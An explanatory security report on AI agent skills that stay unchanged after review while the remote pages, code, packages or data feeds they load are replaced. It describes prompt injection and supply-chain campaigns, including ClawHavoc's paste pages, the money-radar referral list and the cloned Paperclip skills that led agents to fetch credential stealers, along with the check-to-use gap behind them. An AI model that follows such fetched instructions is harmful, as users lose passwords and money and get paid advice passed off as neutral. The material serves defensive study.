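# AI agent skills that stay unchanged while the remote content they load is replaced

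## What an agent skill is and how an agent comes to follow it

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with a few scripts, that an AI agent loads when it has a particular kind of job to do. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run programs and open web pages. Someone publishes a skill, a scanner or human reviewer checks its files, and other people install it. But the folder may not contain everything the agent will read or run. The instructions can send the agent to a web page, or a script can download a software package, and whoever controls that page or package can replace it after the review. The agent's behavior can then change even though the files in the folder are identical to the ones reviewed.

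According to the *Agent Skills Threat Model* from SafeDep, which makes tools for vetting open-source software, the core problem is that "the code that runs is determined at runtime ...". SafeDep adds that ordinary software packages have always had this weakness. Skills extend it to instructions in plain prose.

### What the folder contains

Every skill must have one file, SKILL.md. It opens with a short header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description (at most 1,024 characters) of what the skill does and when to use it. The body below the header contains the instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, places no restrictions on the body: "Write whatever helps agents perform the task effectively." The skill's author can also include scripts, reference documents, templates, images, data files or anything else alongside SKILL.md.

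Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and invented the format, likes to explain it with a skill for handling PDF files. In Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, its current documentation, the folder looks like this:

```
pdf-processing/
├── SKILL.md
├── FORMS.md
├── REFERENCE.md
└── scripts/
    └── fill_form.py
```

SKILL.md explains how to extract text from a PDF and refers the agent to FORMS.md if there is a form to fill in. REFERENCE.md has technical detail, and the script fill_form.py fills in the form. Anyone who knows the job and can write clear directions could produce everything except the script.

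The programmer Simon Willison, who read the specification the day after it came out, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified" in *Agent Skills* (2025). The specification defines no signature to prove who approved the files and no content hash (a short value computed from a file, which changes when the file changes). An author can put a version number in the header's optional metadata, but nothing ties that number to the folder's contents. The specification recommends but does not require that scripts be self-contained or document what else they need. The official validation tool checks that the header is well formed and follows the naming rules, so a skill can pass regardless of what its instructions tell the agent to do.

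An optional header field, allowed-tools, lists tools that the agent may use without asking first. The specification marks it as experimental. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the format, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, acts on the field, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does not read it. Someone who reads the list before installing a skill therefore cannot tell from the skill alone whether the list will have any effect.

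### How the agent loads it

A user may have dozens of skills installed, but a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. So the agent loads each skill in three steps, a design the specification calls progressive disclosure.

When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). The rest of each skill stays on disk.

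When the user asks the agent to extract the text from a PDF and summarise it, the model compares the request with the skill descriptions, judges that pdf-processing fits, and reads all of SKILL.md into its context. The model makes this choice itself, without a separate lookup or rule, based on a description that the skill's author wrote. In Claude Code, the user can also call a skill directly by name.

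In the third step, the agent uses the other files in the folder, but only those the task requires. A summary involves no form, so the agent doesn't read FORMS.md. If the user had wanted a form completed, the agent would have read FORMS.md and run the script.

When an agent runs a script from a skill, ordinarily only the script's output enters the context window, perhaps a line such as "Validation passed", and the source code does not. This saves tokens, and a program does the same thing every time, whereas a model might vary the steps. An agent with access to the files could read the script first, and some skills include scripts partly as reference material. Otherwise, if the script downloads something while running, the model has no sign of it unless the script prints one.

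### Content from outside the folder

A *remote payload* is whatever a skill obtains from outside its package when someone installs it or an agent runs it: instructions, code or data. A *skill shell* is a published package that stays the same and mainly points to content held elsewhere. Neither term implies wrongdoing, and a shell used honestly can be identical to one used to deceive. The sample skill that Li and colleagues print tells the agent to download any PDF that is on the network before processing it, as a user would want. A skill that sends the agent to the current version of a software manual may well serve users better than one that includes an older copy.

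If the payload is code, the computer runs it, and it can take effect without the model reading it or being misled by it. If the payload is text, it enters the context window alongside the user's request and the skill's own instructions. There it can act as *prompt injection*, in which a language model receives text as content but follows it as an instruction, against the user's interest. For example, a web page that is supposed to hold a style guide could also contain a request to send a private file somewhere.

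Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where programmers solved a similar problem by sending the command and the values through separate channels, so the database never executes a value as part of a command. The skill format has no second channel, so the author's instructions and the fetched text are both natural language in one context, and the specification defines no marker to tell them apart. A particular model may still refuse a suspicious instruction, but that would come from its training or the product around it.

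Anthropic's launch post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), advised users to look out for instructions or code that connect the agent to untrusted network sources. Anthropic's current documentation is more specific: "Even trustworthy Skills can be compromised if their external dependencies change over time." A user who heeds this warning has to consider whether the content at a web address could change later, as well as what it contains now.

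Whether a skill can fetch remote content depends on the product, even within one company. Skills that developers run through Anthropic's programming interface, the Claude API, work in a container with no internet access and cannot install new packages. In Claude Code, the same skill has the network access of any other program on the user's computer. On claude.ai, its access depends on the settings that users and administrators choose. A skill that is dangerous on a programmer's laptop because it loads remote content may therefore fail to work in the API container.

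### From one company's format to a shared standard

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Willison noted that OpenAI was absent from the first list of adopters, then added an update on 20 December, when OpenAI's coding agent Codex joined. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

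According to that post, of 22 October 2026, the standard is now governed by the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with Block and OpenAI in December 2025. Anthropic handed it the name, logo, code repositories and web domain. Security writing on skills is unreliable on this point. SafeDep still names Anthropic as the maintainer, while Li and colleagues described the foundation as in charge before the donation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals. Anthropic has proposed that they begin with versioned releases, a formal process for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. The releases would give version numbers to the specification, which has had none so far (Cornelißen, 2026, *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation*), but would not by themselves fix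 the version of any individual skill.

Li and colleagues describe two earlier ways of extending a language model that constrained it more than skills do. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, gave the model a fixed list of operations on the provider's server, and each plugin had to pass a review before it entered the store. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in November 2024, does not require review and allows servers on the user's machine, but the model still calls declared operations with defined inputs. A skill instead gives the model prose instructions to act on with whatever tools it has.

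### Publishing, scanning and installing

Some skills are used only within the company that wrote them. In *Agent Skills*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, Jones describes how employees at Brainlabs submit skills and a person reviews each one before it reaches anyone's agent. Users install public skills from a catalogue called a *registry*, where the checking is mostly automatic.

The largest counts of skills and installations come from skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. It indexes every public skill that ships through Vercel's installation tool and ranks them by installs, according to Vercel's *About skills.sh*. Jones credits it with a million skills and nearly 280 million installations in seven months. Anthropic gives the same two figures without mentioning skills.sh, which makes them look like totals for the whole format, but they cover only one registry, and one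 person can install many skills. Vercel counts what its tool reports from users who opt in, and it noticed people trying to inflate their numbers within days of opening, according to its *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. The scale is still impressive, even if the true figure is much lower.

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, another agent platform. *ClawHub*, an apparently unofficial guide, says publishers need a GitHub account at least 14 days old. It also tells readers to treat every community skill as untrusted code, because criminals have already used the registry to spread malware.

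Both registries rely on the *install-time scan*, an automated check of a skill's files before or at installation. Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, supply the audits for skills.sh. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the registry hides a skill with a bad result from its rankings and search, and warns anyone who opens the skill's page directly. The installation tool shows the audit results and a risk level before it adds a skill. Skills that the review judges safe go through without human involvement. ClawHub shows a scan status from VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and also uses user reports and moderation. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* suggests that users also check the owner, the source, the latest version and the permissions a skill needs.

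OpenClaw tells its users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". Vercel says that it cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill it lists, and leaves it to users to decide whether they trust the publisher and to read the contents before they install. A careful reader will catch a good deal of crudely malicious content that way. With a skill shell, though, the reader finds only a web address or a package name, and following it shows only what it returns that day.

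Installing a skill is quick. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* describes a single command that, at launch, could install skills for more than a dozen agents. In Claude Code, a skill is a folder in the right place on disk, and the agent finds it without further setup.

According to Li and colleagues, the user has approved the skill's description and, if they looked at it, the text of SKILL.md at that moment, although the agent will go on treating the skill as approved in later sessions. No header field requires an author to list the files a skill will read or the network addresses it will contact. A user who wants such a list has to compile it by hand from the body and every script in the folder, and it will still leave out anything that a downloaded script contacts later.

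## Why an unchanged skill can carry a changing attack

Suppose a careful user compiles that list, opens every address, looks up every package and finds nothing wrong. The user's conclusion is correct only for that day. A little notation shows why.

Let P be the published package, R(t) the remote payload as it stands at time t, and u the task the user sets. The agent's behavior at time t is then

B(t) = f(P, R(t), u)

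where f stands for everything else: the model, the product around it and the permissions of the session. (This is tidier than life. A model can handle the same request differently on two occasions, and vendors replace models. Neither complication makes a review reach any further.) A reviewer at time 0 reads P, may read R(0), and may try out a few tasks. Users who run the skill later get f(P, R(t), u). Once R(t) differs from R(0), the reviewer's results describe a system that nobody is running any more.

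A review at time 0 can't reveal the remote content R(t) that a skill will load later, because the harmful version may not exist yet. Testing more tasks usually catches more problems, but it can't catch this one. Li and colleagues write that when a package turns malicious later, "no malicious artifact exists anywhere in the supply chain" at review time. A content hash of the skill P doesn't help either, since it matches before and after the remote content changes.

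A reviewer of P can still find the dependence, as an address or a package name. Li and colleagues call a skill that fetches its instructions "a pointer rather than a specification", and conclude that reviewing a pointer establishes nothing about what it will lead to. They are correct, but knowing that a skill is a pointer and who controls its target is still useful. This knowledge can be incomplete, because R(t) may send the agent to another address that does not appear in P.

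### The gap between checking and using

Security researchers have long called this kind of weakness time-of-check to time-of-use. The *check-to-use gap* is the time between checking something and using it, during which it can change. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examines this gap in AI agents that check a file or a service's response and then act after something has altered it. The paper presents a benchmark of 66 tasks and tests three countermeasures, which together cut the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

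In that setting, the same agent does both the checking and the using within one task. With a skill, a registry or a user checks it, and an agent may use it months later. The remote content can also change again before each run.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and traced much of what they describe to four root causes. One is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Rashidi includes here permissions that outlast the job they were for, files that change after an agent has read them, tools whose declared behavior nobody rechecks, and skills that a user approves once. The grouping is useful, but Rashidi presents it as an interpretation. Rashidi's account of skills comes from an earlier version of Li and colleagues' analysis, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for the same claim.

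Rashidi also suggests that checking again immediately before use, a defense against one of these failures, might work against others. For a skill shell, its value depends heavily on what gets checked again, because a scanner that rereads the unchanged P before every run will return the same clean result every time.

### Four channels for changing content

A remote payload can reach the agent or the user's computer through at least four channels.

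| Channel | Who controls it | What the model sees | What a reviewer of the package sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on a web page | Anyone who can edit the page or take over its address | The text, in the context window | An address, and a sentence telling the agent to follow what is there |
| Code fetched at run time | Anyone who can change the file at that address | The download step if the agent performs it; only the output if a script does | An address, and a step that runs whatever arrives |
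| Deferred dependency | The package's publisher, and the publishers of any packages it needs in turn | Usually only the script's output | A package name with no fixed version |
| Data feed | The feed's operator | The values, which look like any other values | An address, and perhaps a description of the data |

A popular skill from Vercel, skills.sh's *web-design-guidelines* (2026), has the agent check a web interface's code against Vercel's design rules. The skill itself is a few lines long. The rules are in a file in another code repository, and the agent fetches a fresh copy before each review. ClawHub's automatic scan of a copy of this skill, reported in ClawHub's *Web Design Guidelines* (2026), notes that the skill has the agent treat the fetched text as "operational instructions", including instructions on how to format its output, and not merely as reference material. According to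 *skills registry threat models* (2026), an essay on the design of skill catalogues, whoever controls a page loaded this way becomes "a participant in the agent's prompt".

**Code fetched at run time.** A model may refuse a suspicious instruction on a page, but it can judge fetched code only if it reads the code before the computer runs it. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a list of 19 attack vectors, includes the common shortcut of downloading a program and running it in one step, which leaves no chance to inspect it. Snyk's *agentskills-io* (2026) audits a legitimate skill that fetches a validation tool from the Agent Skills format's own repository and executes it. Snyk rated the risk medium. It found that a remote repository determined what would run, but didn't claim that the tool was harmful.

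A *deferred dependency* is a software package that a skill names without fixing its version, so the skill can later install a harmful version. A Python script can list the packages it needs in comments at the top, and a common tool will install their newest versions whenever the script runs. SafeDep, which demonstrated the problem with such a script, points out that neither Python's format nor the tool is at fault, since both let authors fix versions but don't require it.

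According to *skills registry threat models*, a registry's scanner usually judges whether a dependency suits the skill's stated purpose, without examining what the package does. Language models sometimes write scripts that install packages that don't exist, using plausible names they invented, and whoever later registers such a name controls what the script installs. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, describes cases in which the visible skill "stays a benign wrapper" and an installed package does the harm. The harmful behavior can look like part of the skill's task, as when reading credentials passes for setting up a login.

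The skill's author may not know about the attack. PromptArmor's *50 percent of skills include external packages and urls* lists among the risks that third parties can change what a package or address returns after someone has approved the skill. Many projects can also depend on the same package. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people write and maintain skills, notes that a single package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, can have more than 100,000 dependents.

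A data feed can change what an agent does without containing any instructions. Snyk's *docs* (2026) describes a skill whose documentation calls for fetching remote service descriptions at run time and converting them into tools for the agent. These descriptions are machine-readable lists of what a web service can do. If the operator edits a description, the agent's tools change.

A simpler, hypothetical case is a skill that recommends suppliers from a live price list. If someone alters one price, the agent can follow the skill correctly and still recommend a different supplier because of the false figure. None of the nineteen threat scenarios in Li and colleagues' taxonomy quite covers this. The closest, indirect injection, requires the retrieved content to contain adversarial instructions, and a detector looking for instructions would find none here. The damage is narrower, though, because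 a false price can misdirect a purchase but can't by itself make the agent send a private file to someone else.

### Where the channels fall in Li and colleagues' taxonomy

Li and colleagues sort their nineteen scenarios into seven categories: supply chain compromise, consent abuse, prompt injection, code execution, data exfiltration, persistence and propagation between agents. They compiled the scenarios partly from public reports and partly by asking what each feature of the format fails to prevent, so a scenario's inclusion doesn't mean that the attack has happened.

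Li and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for remote payloads. Harmful text on a fetched page comes under prompt injection, while fetched code and deferred dependencies come under code execution. The timing of the attack comes under consent abuse, in a scenario called post-installation modification, where someone alters a skill after the user has approved it. When researchers at Air Security staged an attack through an outside documentation page, Li and colleagues filed it under both prompt injection and post-installation modification, although nobody had modified the skill. A defender who works through the taxonomy one row at a time could therefore deal with modified packages but not with this attack.

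They attribute indirect injection and remote code fetching to the specification, because it lets instructions send the agent anywhere and doesn't separate what comes back from the skill author's own text. They attribute deferred dependencies to the way the ecosystem distributes software. They think platforms and skill authors can reduce indirect injection and deferred dependencies under the present specification, but that properly blocking remote code fetching would require changing it.

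### Updates and skills that rewrite themselves

When a publisher releases an update, P itself changes. The new files have a different content hash, a scanner can examine them, and a user with both versions can compare them. This doesn't make updates safe. *Skills registry threat models* reports that many products update skills automatically at the next launch, and that they almost never ask the user again when a new version needs more access than the old one, such as to another secret key. But someone investigating later can still compare the two versions. If only R(t) has changed, the investigator has just one set of files, with nothing malicious in it.

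A skill that rewrites its own files also changes P, on one user's computer. Comparing the installed folder with the published one will reveal the difference, but a difference doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because people adapt skills to their own needs after installing them. *From Registry to Repository* describes legitimate skills drifting through such edits.

Attackers can combine the methods. *MalSkillBench* includes a skill called project-init that attaches itself to the agent's session lifecycle when it first runs. Every later session then fetches and runs code that the attacker controls, even if the user never calls the skill again. The skill makes one local change, and the rest of the attack depends on R(t). Deleting the skill's folder may not be enough to stop the attack.

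### What the user is trusting

Li and colleagues distinguish the set of actions a skill declares, D, from the set of actions available to the agent in that session, A. D includes whatever the skill's description and optional header fields state. A includes everything the agent could do: read and write files, contact the network, and start programs. D is a subset of A. For example, a skill for summarising PDFs might declare that it reads PDFs and writes summaries, while A also includes reading every other file in the user's account.

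The specification does not confine a skill to D. Any instruction that arrives, including a remote payload, can therefore use the remainder, A \ D, without requesting a new permission. The size of A depends on the product. In a container with no network access, A is small and R(t) never arrives.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that installing a skill doesn't enlarge A, the powers the agent's session already had. Installation gives the skill the authority to direct those powers.

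The user's approval makes sense only if several assumptions hold, including that the description is accurate, since both the user and the model choose the skill based on it. Pandey and colleagues compared what developers declare with what their files appear able to do, across 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools in the allowed-tools field, and 59% of those lists understated what the package could do (88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp). The sample leaves out both the most popular skills and the unused ones, and a language model inferred the capabilities by reading the files, so these are not rates for all skills. They also cover only P, and a skill could correctly declare everything in its own files and still fetch a page that contains instructions to do something else.

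Li and colleagues treat the allowed-tools field as a restriction that some products ignore. Pandey and colleagues argue that it restricts nothing even where a product acts on it, because in at least one major agent every tool left off the list remains callable. The second reading seems better, since the specification defines the field as a list of pre-approved tools. It also explains why skill authors declare too few tools, because they lose only a little convenience by leaving one off the list. On Android and in browsers, where an app cannot use a permission it hasn't requested, researchers have mostly found developers requesting too much.

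The user's one approval covers f(P, R(0), u) at best, but the user also assumes that it covers all later runs. That would be reasonable if the runs were alike, but by the fortieth run the agent may be following a page the user has never seen.

Li and colleagues find that approval attaches to the skill's identity, so anyone who changes the content afterwards inherits the trust. *Skills registry threat models* reports that the file listing a user's installed skills typically stores a name and version but not the bytes, and that after a rename or transfer, an update can bring in a skill with a different owner. Tying approval to a content hash of P would deal with altered packages but not with a skill shell, whose package never changes.

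Finally, the user assumes that a linked page will not change. This assumption can fail even when the author is honest. The page's owner can edit it for good reasons, or an attacker can take over the owner's account. If a publisher gives up a package name, someone else may be able to register it and send a new release to everyone who still depends on it.

### Honest skills that need live content

Legitimate skills also load remote content, which makes the practice hard to ban. Vercel's design skill, which had about 840,000 recorded installs on skills.sh, fetches its rules so that they stay current. ClawHub's scanner reported that the skill's behavior could change "without a registry version update", as its author intended. Snyk's *claude-api* (2026) gives a medium risk rating to a skill for programming with Anthropic's models because it consults live documentation, which developers would want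 for a service that changes every few weeks.

Freezing the content also creates a risk that it will fall out of date. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), a study of skills that describe software projects, warns that this can happen without producing any error. *From Registry to Repository* explains that this is worse for an agent than for a person, because a person can often see that a manual is outdated and work around it, while an agent may carry out the outdated step. For example, a skill with a fixed copy of last year's documentation could keep recommending a setting that the software's makers have since found to be insecure.

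Structure alone therefore can't show that a skill is malicious. A legitimate shell and a malicious one can have the same files, the same address and, at time 0, the same content at that address. Scanners that flag every outside dependency will flag many legitimate skills, and users who see enough of these warnings will presumably stop reading them. ClawHub's scanner recommended that the author include the rules in the package or fix them to a reviewed version. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for design rules, but not for a live price list, which is only useful if it stays current.

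### An invented example with 5,000 installations

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to judge how replacing remote content differs from publishing a bad update. A skill has 5,000 installations, each of which runs twice a week at even intervals and fetches the same page every time. That makes 10,000 runs a week, or about 1,430 a day.

Once the page's owner replaces the content with something harmful, about 1,430 runs a day load it. If the attacker had instead published a harmful update to the package, and 10% of installations had adopted it per week, the update would have reached 500 installations in the first week, or about 71 a day.

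The first figure counts runs and the second counts installations, but the comparison survives. With evenly spaced use, every run in the first three and a half days comes from a different installation, so the replaced page also reaches about 1,430 new installations a day, twenty times as many as the update. (If people used the skill at random times instead, some would run it repeatedly and others not at all, and the page would reach about 2,900 installations in three days instead of about 4,290.)

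After three days the registry delists the skill. Assume that this also blocks further updates.

| | Replaced remote content | Harmful package update |
|---|---|---|
| Installations that can run the harmful version by the end of day 3 | 5,000 | about 214 |
| Harmful runs by the end of day 3 | about 4,290 | about 92 |
| Harmful runs per day after delisting | about 1,430 | about 61 |

Delisting stops new users from finding the skill in that registry. In the update case, it also keeps the number of affected installations at 214. But delisting doesn't affect the replaced page, which the existing 5,000 copies keep fetching. They would run it about 38,600 more times over the next 27 days.

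The twentyfold difference depends on slow updating. If every copy updates itself whenever the agent starts, a harmful update spreads about as fast as a replaced page, and the attacker's remaining advantage is that the installed files never change. But all 5,000 installations depend on the same page, so they all stop receiving the payload at once if the hosting company takes it down, whereas a harmful update remains on each disk until someone removes it. Taking down the page won't recover stolen passwords, undo changes the payload made to a user's computer, or reveal what the page contained. If the owner restores the original text before the takedown, an investigator will find only R(0), unless someone saved a copy of the harmful version.

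Delisting is even less effective when a skill has spread beyond its original listing. People copy skill folders from one another, and in *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills from GitHub, 50.5% of the files exactly duplicate another file. A copy of a skill shell contains the same address as the original, so whoever replaces the page also reaches people who got the skill under another name or from a source unknown to the registry. Li and colleagues treat these surviving copies as a separate threat with no available solution, because the skill format has no way to signal to installed copies that a registry has withdrawn the skill.

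## Criminal campaigns that changed what a skill delivered

By the end of January 2026, criminals were publishing skills that sent agents and their users to harmful content outside the package. Attackers have since used different methods, though press reports tend to treat them as one. Some kept the harmful content on a page or server they could edit at any time. Others waited until a skill had a following and then edited its files.

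### ClawHavoc and its paste pages

The first large case was a campaign that published fake skills on ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry. The security company Koi named the campaign in *ClawHavoc* (2026), which describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then listed on ClawHub. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign.

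The attackers disguised these 335 skills as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube tools, software updaters and the like. They wrote professional-looking documentation claiming that each skill would not work until the user installed a helper program. Windows users got a link to a download on GitHub. Mac users got a link to a paste page, where anyone can post text publicly, and directions to copy a script from it into the command line. That script fetched a second one from the attackers' server, and the second script fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

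For a Mac user, then, the skill supplied a web address and a false reason to visit it. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that the paste pages let attackers update the payload without modifying the published skill. Whoever controlled the page or the server could do so at any time after ClawHub had looked at the files. But Unit 42 does not report seeing anyone replace a page. The pages that Koi followed already led to malware, so in the notation used earlier, R(0) was harmful too. Being able to replace it would have helped the attackers mainly when someone blocked a server.

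In Koi's account, the user does the copying and pasting. Trend Micro found the same malware in skills on ClawHub and another registry, SkillsMP, and describes attackers moving from deceiving people to manipulating their agents. In its account, the user only has to type a password into a deceptive dialog box.

Two skills outside the main campaign came closer to relying entirely on a remote payload. Both searched a prediction market, as advertised. Among hundreds of lines of working code, one line contacted a server during each search and ran whatever came back. When Koi queried the server, the server returned a command that would have given the attacker live control of the computer. At another time the server could have returned nothing, and a tester would have seen a working search tool.

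Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese security company, gives a much higher total than Koi's: 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts as of 5 February. Koi counted the skills listed at the time of its audit, whereas Antiy counted everything in ClawHub's historical repository, including packages since removed. Koi also did its count while attackers were still publishing skills in large numbers. It disclosed its findings on 1 February, and by Antiy's timeline attackers had published 386 malicious skills the day before. These differences explain why Antiy's figure is higher, but perhaps not the whole gap, since Koi's running total had reached only 824 by 16 February. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* gives another count, of 28 skills from 27 to 29 January and 386 from 31 January to 2 February. The counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

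The package counts are also a poor measure of how many criminals were involved, since two accounts uploaded 1,067 (90%) of the 1,184 packages Antiy counted. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share fell from 12% to under 8%.

### More screening, and the same lure with new servers

When the flood of malicious skills began, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, quickly added a reporting feature that hides a skill once three different users have reported it. On 2 February, the malware-checking service VirusTotal announced in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within days. ClawHub then had VirusTotal screen skills on publication, added a code-level check called ClawScan,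 and blocked downloads of skills that these checks flagged. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would also document what each skill does and run its own analysis tool on all of them.

Unit 42 studied the registry between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were doing most of the screening, and found five malicious skills that users could still download. Two of them, published in May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They repeated ClawHavoc's method of using a fake prerequisite, a paste page and a script that fetched malware, and changed only the server and the malware. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of the two and had no verdict on the other.

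In this case the attackers published new skills that kept their template but changed the servers behind it. A blocklist of ClawHavoc's servers would have missed both skills. A check for the template should have done better, since more than 300 earlier skills had used it. Blocking the old servers was still worthwhile, because Unit 42 found new skills using the main one more than three months after researchers had exposed it. A third skill also relied on that server. JFrog, another security company, had publicly described the skill in March, and it was still available in mid-May.

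OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 has no figure for how many malicious skills the screening stopped, so the five it missed do not give a failure rate. The study also ended before NVIDIA joined, so its results don't measure how well the current combination works.

### Money-radar's remote product list

The fourth skill, money-radar, was a tool for comparing brokers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Every time someone used it, the agent first had to download a product list from an outside website. The list gave a referral link for each of about 60 products in eight categories, and SKILL.md instructed the agent to always use those links. The publisher could earn a commission when a user signed up through one.

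The publisher could change the recommendations by editing that one remote file. If a different broker started paying more, the publisher could add it to the list, and the next user to ask about brokers would hear about it without any update to the skill. Unit 42 calls this runtime affiliate injection. Affiliate fraud usually involves hijacking a link that the victim was already going to click, but here the agent produces the recommendation itself, and the user takes it for advice.

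The scheme needs no malware. The agent downloads a list, reads it and answers the user's question about money. It steals no password and runs no hidden program, so a malware scanner has nothing to find. The list doesn't need to contain an instruction, because the instruction to use the links is written openly in SKILL.md, in Chinese. The harm comes later, when someone opens an account with a worse broker because of a paid recommendation. This resembles the hypothetical price list described earlier, except that the skill's own publisher controls the data.

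Money-radar is also built much like Vercel's design skill. The important difference is who benefits from the remote file. Unit 42 was also suspicious because the website had already appeared in campaigns that tricked visitors into pasting harmful commands.

It is less clear whether money-radar was criminal. Comparison websites commonly earn money from referral links, so much depends on what the publisher told users about the commissions. The case is better evidence of remote control than of fraud, though Unit 42 shows only that the publisher could change the list and records no actual changes.

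The fifth skill also made money without malware. It directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator then bought the token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.

### The Paperclip copies on skills.sh

In July 2026, an attacker targeted users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, through skills.sh, Vercel's registry. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, gives enough dates to show what changed and when.

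On 2 July, the attacker registered a web domain and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's and copied the tool's entire code repository, including its skills. By 5 July, skills.sh was recording installs of the copied skills, whose files were still identical to the originals. On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skills unchanged. On 11 July, the attacker added the same setup document in seven places and made the skills refer to it. The document instructed agents to download and run code from the attacker's server, and it described the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported one. The downloaded code collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker.

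The skills' files changed, so P on 11 July was different from P on 5 July, but the listings kept their names and the installs they had built up while clean. The attacker could also replace the remote code by changing what the server returned, but every response that Zenity Labs captured from it contained the same program. On 30 July, the attacker moved one part of the malware to a new server address by editing code in the repository.

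A content hash would have revealed the switch on 11 July, but not an edit to a ClawHavoc paste page. Zenity Labs could reconstruct the campaign almost day by day, partly because GitHub's history recorded the edits and the Internet Archive had saved registry pages. If the setup document had been there from the start, pointing to a harmless page, and the attacker had changed only that page, GitHub's history would have no record of the switch.

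Anyone who read only the main skill files would still have missed the harmful step. Those files described legitimate tasks, and the agent was to open the setup document only when someone needed to install or start Paperclip. Progressive disclosure, which is meant to save space in the context window, also kept the harmful step out of the file people were most likely to read.

Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August while testing a large batch of skills to prepare for a talk at the Black Hat security conference. It has a live agent use each skill in a sealed environment with fake credentials as bait, and records what happens. By then the skills had been malicious for three weeks and had repeatedly appeared among the registry's trending entries. The same attacker had also published two Python packages containing password-stealing code on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Defenders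 there spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that people who had already installed the skills still had to remove them by hand.

The 1.7 million installs reported in headlines is the sum of the counters for the whole family of skills, and Zenity Labs stresses that it does not know how many separate victims there were. Individual skills had counters near 300,000, and six counters of that size come to roughly 1.7 million, so the total may largely count the same installations once per skill. Some installs may also have been fake, since Vercel had previously noticed people inflating their numbers. An installed copy stole nothing until an agent ran the malicious code, which many agents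 may never have had reason to do.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes attackers who let downloads accumulate before attacking. They waited six days, according to Zenity Labs' dates. Most of the installs probably came after the wait, since the registry's 24-hour ranking for 11 July shows only 46,600 installs across six of the skills.

### Cases reported from August to December 2026

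Zenity (2026) said in the press release for its Black Hat talk that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. More than 30% of the dangerous ones had Claude Code or OpenClaw download files from an attacker's server and run them. One malicious skill had been installed over 250,000 times and had gone undetected for several months.

Zenity's release also describes a skill that installed an unfamiliar Python package. When the researchers investigated, they found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved and left empty. If a skill installed one of these empty packages, whoever controlled the name could add code later without changing the skill. Zenity does not say that any published skill already depended on these names, so they are at most evidence of preparation.

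A related case in October involved no skill. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file, a text file of standing instructions for coding agents, on a customer's computer. Someone had written it to look like ordinary engineering guidelines, and nobody knew how it had got there. It instructed OpenAI's Codex to install a package from npm, the JavaScript registry. The package was part of a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Like a skill shell, the file contained no malware itself, and its effect depended on the contents of an outside package. Forever's software stopped the installation, and npm later removed the package, so any remaining copies of the file should have nothing to install.

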